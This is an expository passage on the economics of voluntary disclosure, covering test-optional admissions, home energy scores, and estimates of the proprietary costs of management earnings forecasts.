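Sellers with many scores must choose which ones to disclose, a choice that Farina and colleagues studied. Business schools publicize the rankings in which they did well, according to Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith (2013), and mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. Fees and missing scores explain little of this selectivity, because each seller already pays to publicize some of its scores.

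Manuel Frondel, Andreas Gerster and Colin Vance (2020) studied the disclosure of homes' energy efficiency. Benndorf and colleagues report that owners cut their asking prices only once disclosure became mandatory, and that those who had not disclosed before made larger cuts.

Skeptical buyers pay the right price on average for houses with no disclosed energy score, whether the owners were deterred by a fee or had no score to disclose. A mandate would then lower the prices of the worst of these houses and raise those of the best, leaving the average unchanged. If buyers are naive, a mandate lowers the average. In the earlier example with free certificates and partly naive buyers, it would cut the average price of machines with previously undisclosed scores from 20 to 10. The fall in house prices is therefore more direct evidence of naive buyers than any count of hidden scores could be. The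 evidence would be stronger if it came from sale prices rather than asking prices, which also reflect what owners expect buyers to notice.

### Optional test scores in college admissions

Under a test-optional policy, a college lets applicants decide whether to send their standardized test scores. Every explanation for silence is plausible here, even though the argument for unraveling seems to apply because scores are verifiable and cheap to send. Some applicants never took the test, and others may not know which scores a particular college considers good. A college may also promise not to hold a missing score against anyone, which amounts to deliberately adopting naive beliefs.

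If one applicant in five has no score, the thresholds are the same as for the machines. The threshold is about 31 if admissions officers draw the correct inference when an applicant submits no score, and 50 if the college keeps its promise and credits every such applicant with the overall average. Researchers could not tell which was happening by counting missing scores, because a larger number of untested applicants could produce the same count.

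Researchers would need to see the withheld scores and compare the admission chances of similar applicants who did and did not send one. An applicant who withholds a score that would have helped makes the same kind of mistake as the silent workers in the laboratory. If applicants gain by withholding low scores, admissions officers are treating missing scores leniently. That would not prove the officers are naive, because a college cares about more than test scores and may choose to be lenient to admit applicants whom a harsher reading would exclude.

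### Why tests of proprietary costs disagree

Verrecchia built the costly-disclosure model for companies, but the evidence from them is the least consistent. In their work on noisy processing, Bertomeu and colleagues cite a selected sample of American companies from 2004 to 2015 in which managers issued annual earnings forecasts 54 percent of the time on average. If rivals make disclosure costly, companies that face more dangerous rivals should forecast less, but studies disagree on whether they do.

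Researchers cannot observe the harm that rivals would do if a company disclosed its information, so they use a stand-in such as the size of the company's investment projects. The stand-in usually affects more than that harm. A company planning a large factory has more to lose by talking about it, but its managers are also more likely to know something worth disclosing.

Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and larger projects raise both the share of managers who have a score and the cost of showing it:

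| Managers with a score | Disclosure cost | Companies that disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 9% |
| 40% | 20 | 14% |
| 60% | 30 | 16% |
| 80% | 40 | 13% |
| 100% | 50 | 0% |

Disclosure rises and then falls as companies' projects get larger. Proprietary costs would therefore appear to encourage disclosure in a study of companies with small projects and discourage it in a study of companies with large ones, while a straight line fitted to all of them might show no relationship. American management forecasts follow this hump-shaped pattern as capital spending increases, which supports an explanation that combines fees and missing scores over one that uses either alone.

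A second difficulty is that competition does not always make disclosure more costly. Smith points out in a lecture that news of a company's lower production costs can discourage rivals, so a company in a highly competitive industry may gain more by announcing such news. Researchers who measure competition without accounting for what the news is about will average opposite effects.

Bertomeu and colleagues explain the disagreement by suggesting that investors misread disclosures. Their explanation depends on the lower of their two thresholds, where a market is unlikely to stay. The hump explains the disagreement without relying on such an equilibrium, so it is more convincing.

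### Costs inferred from 19,060 firm-years of forecasts

Companies' published forecasts include plenty of bad news, but if every company faced the same disclosure cost, no manager would publish news below the threshold. A forecast that falls below what investors assume about silent companies is especially hard to explain, because the manager could have had a higher share price by saying nothing. Assuming that some managers have no information to disclose does not solve the problem, since informed managers would still hide everything below a threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues therefore use 19,060 firm-years of data to estimate a model in which each company has its own private cost.

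An earnings surprise here is the difference between a company's earnings per share and what analysts expected, divided by the standard deviation of actual earnings per share. The average forecast is 0.21 standard deviations above analysts' expectations, but forecasts spread widely on both sides.

The obvious obstacle is that nobody sees the forecasts that managers withheld. Bertomeu and colleagues get around it by using the earnings that companies later reported, which are available whether or not there was a forecast. They treat these earnings as the manager's expectation plus an unpredictable error. The estimation then has three steps:

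1. Find how the probability of a forecast varies with later earnings.
2. Use the errors in published forecasts to work out how much managers knew in advance.
3. Find the distribution of costs that would make managers with that knowledge forecast as often as they did.

Their estimates from the first step imply that about 34 percent of companies whose earnings match expectations issue a forecast, compared with 38 percent of companies one unit above expectations and 30 percent of companies one unit below. Since good news makes a forecast only slightly more likely, something else must account for most of the difference between companies that forecast and companies that do not, and the only other factor in this model is the cost.

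The resulting average cost is 1.77 units, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.48 to 2.06. The standard deviation of costs is 4.04, about six times the standard deviation of managers' expectations, which is 0.65.

If every company had the same disclosure cost of 1.77, only about three in a thousand would have news good enough to justify issuing a forecast, and all their forecasts would be far above expectations. The model can match the data because it lets costs vary. When costs average 1.77 with a standard deviation of 4.04, about a third of companies have a negative cost, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. These companies account for roughly nine in ten of the forecasts that the model predicts.

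Most of the companies that forecast bear no cost in doing so, so the average of 1.77 is easy to misread. The wide spread in costs also helps explain why tests of proprietary costs disagree. Raising every company's cost by half a unit, more than a quarter of the average, would reduce the share that forecast by only about four percentage points, an effect that a rough measure of rivalry could easily miss.

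The estimates assume that managers' forecasts equal their true expectations, and that both expectations and costs follow normal distributions. A company with a cost of 3 and one with a cost of 10 both stay silent in almost all circumstances, so the data provide little information about how high the high costs are, and the estimates of those costs rely heavily on the assumed normal distribution.

The estimates also assume that costs are unrelated to the news. Bertomeu and colleagues relax this assumption. If good news comes with much lower costs (a correlation below about −0.15), no distribution of costs fits the data. If good news comes with higher costs, many estimates fit, and when the link is strong, the average cost could be high or even negative. The proprietary explanation predicts this link between good news and higher costs, because good news attracts rivals, so the estimates are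 least reliable where that explanation is most likely to be true.

Investors must price silent companies correctly. Bertomeu and colleagues put the expected surprise of a silent company at −0.11, which balances the favorable news from companies that forecast. If investors naively assumed that silent companies were average, the estimated cost would fall only from 1.77 to 1.66. Because the estimate changes so little, it cannot show whether investors are naive.

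The model also underpredicts the average forecast, putting it about 0.11 above analysts' expectations when the actual figure is 0.21. Slight over-optimism in managers' forecasts could explain the difference, and so could costs that are not normally distributed. Closing the gap would hardly change the average cost.

The estimates also cannot separate a fee from a missing score, because the model treats a missing score as a very high cost. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that missing information alone cannot explain the data, because managers often issue no forecast before small positive surprises. But some of those managers may not have known the surprise was coming, which weakens this evidence. The bad-news forecasts are stronger evidence, because no disclosure threshold can explain them. They show that companies differ in what they gain or lose by disclosing, but not how much of the difference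 comes from rivals, lawsuits, the work of preparing a forecast or having no information to disclose.
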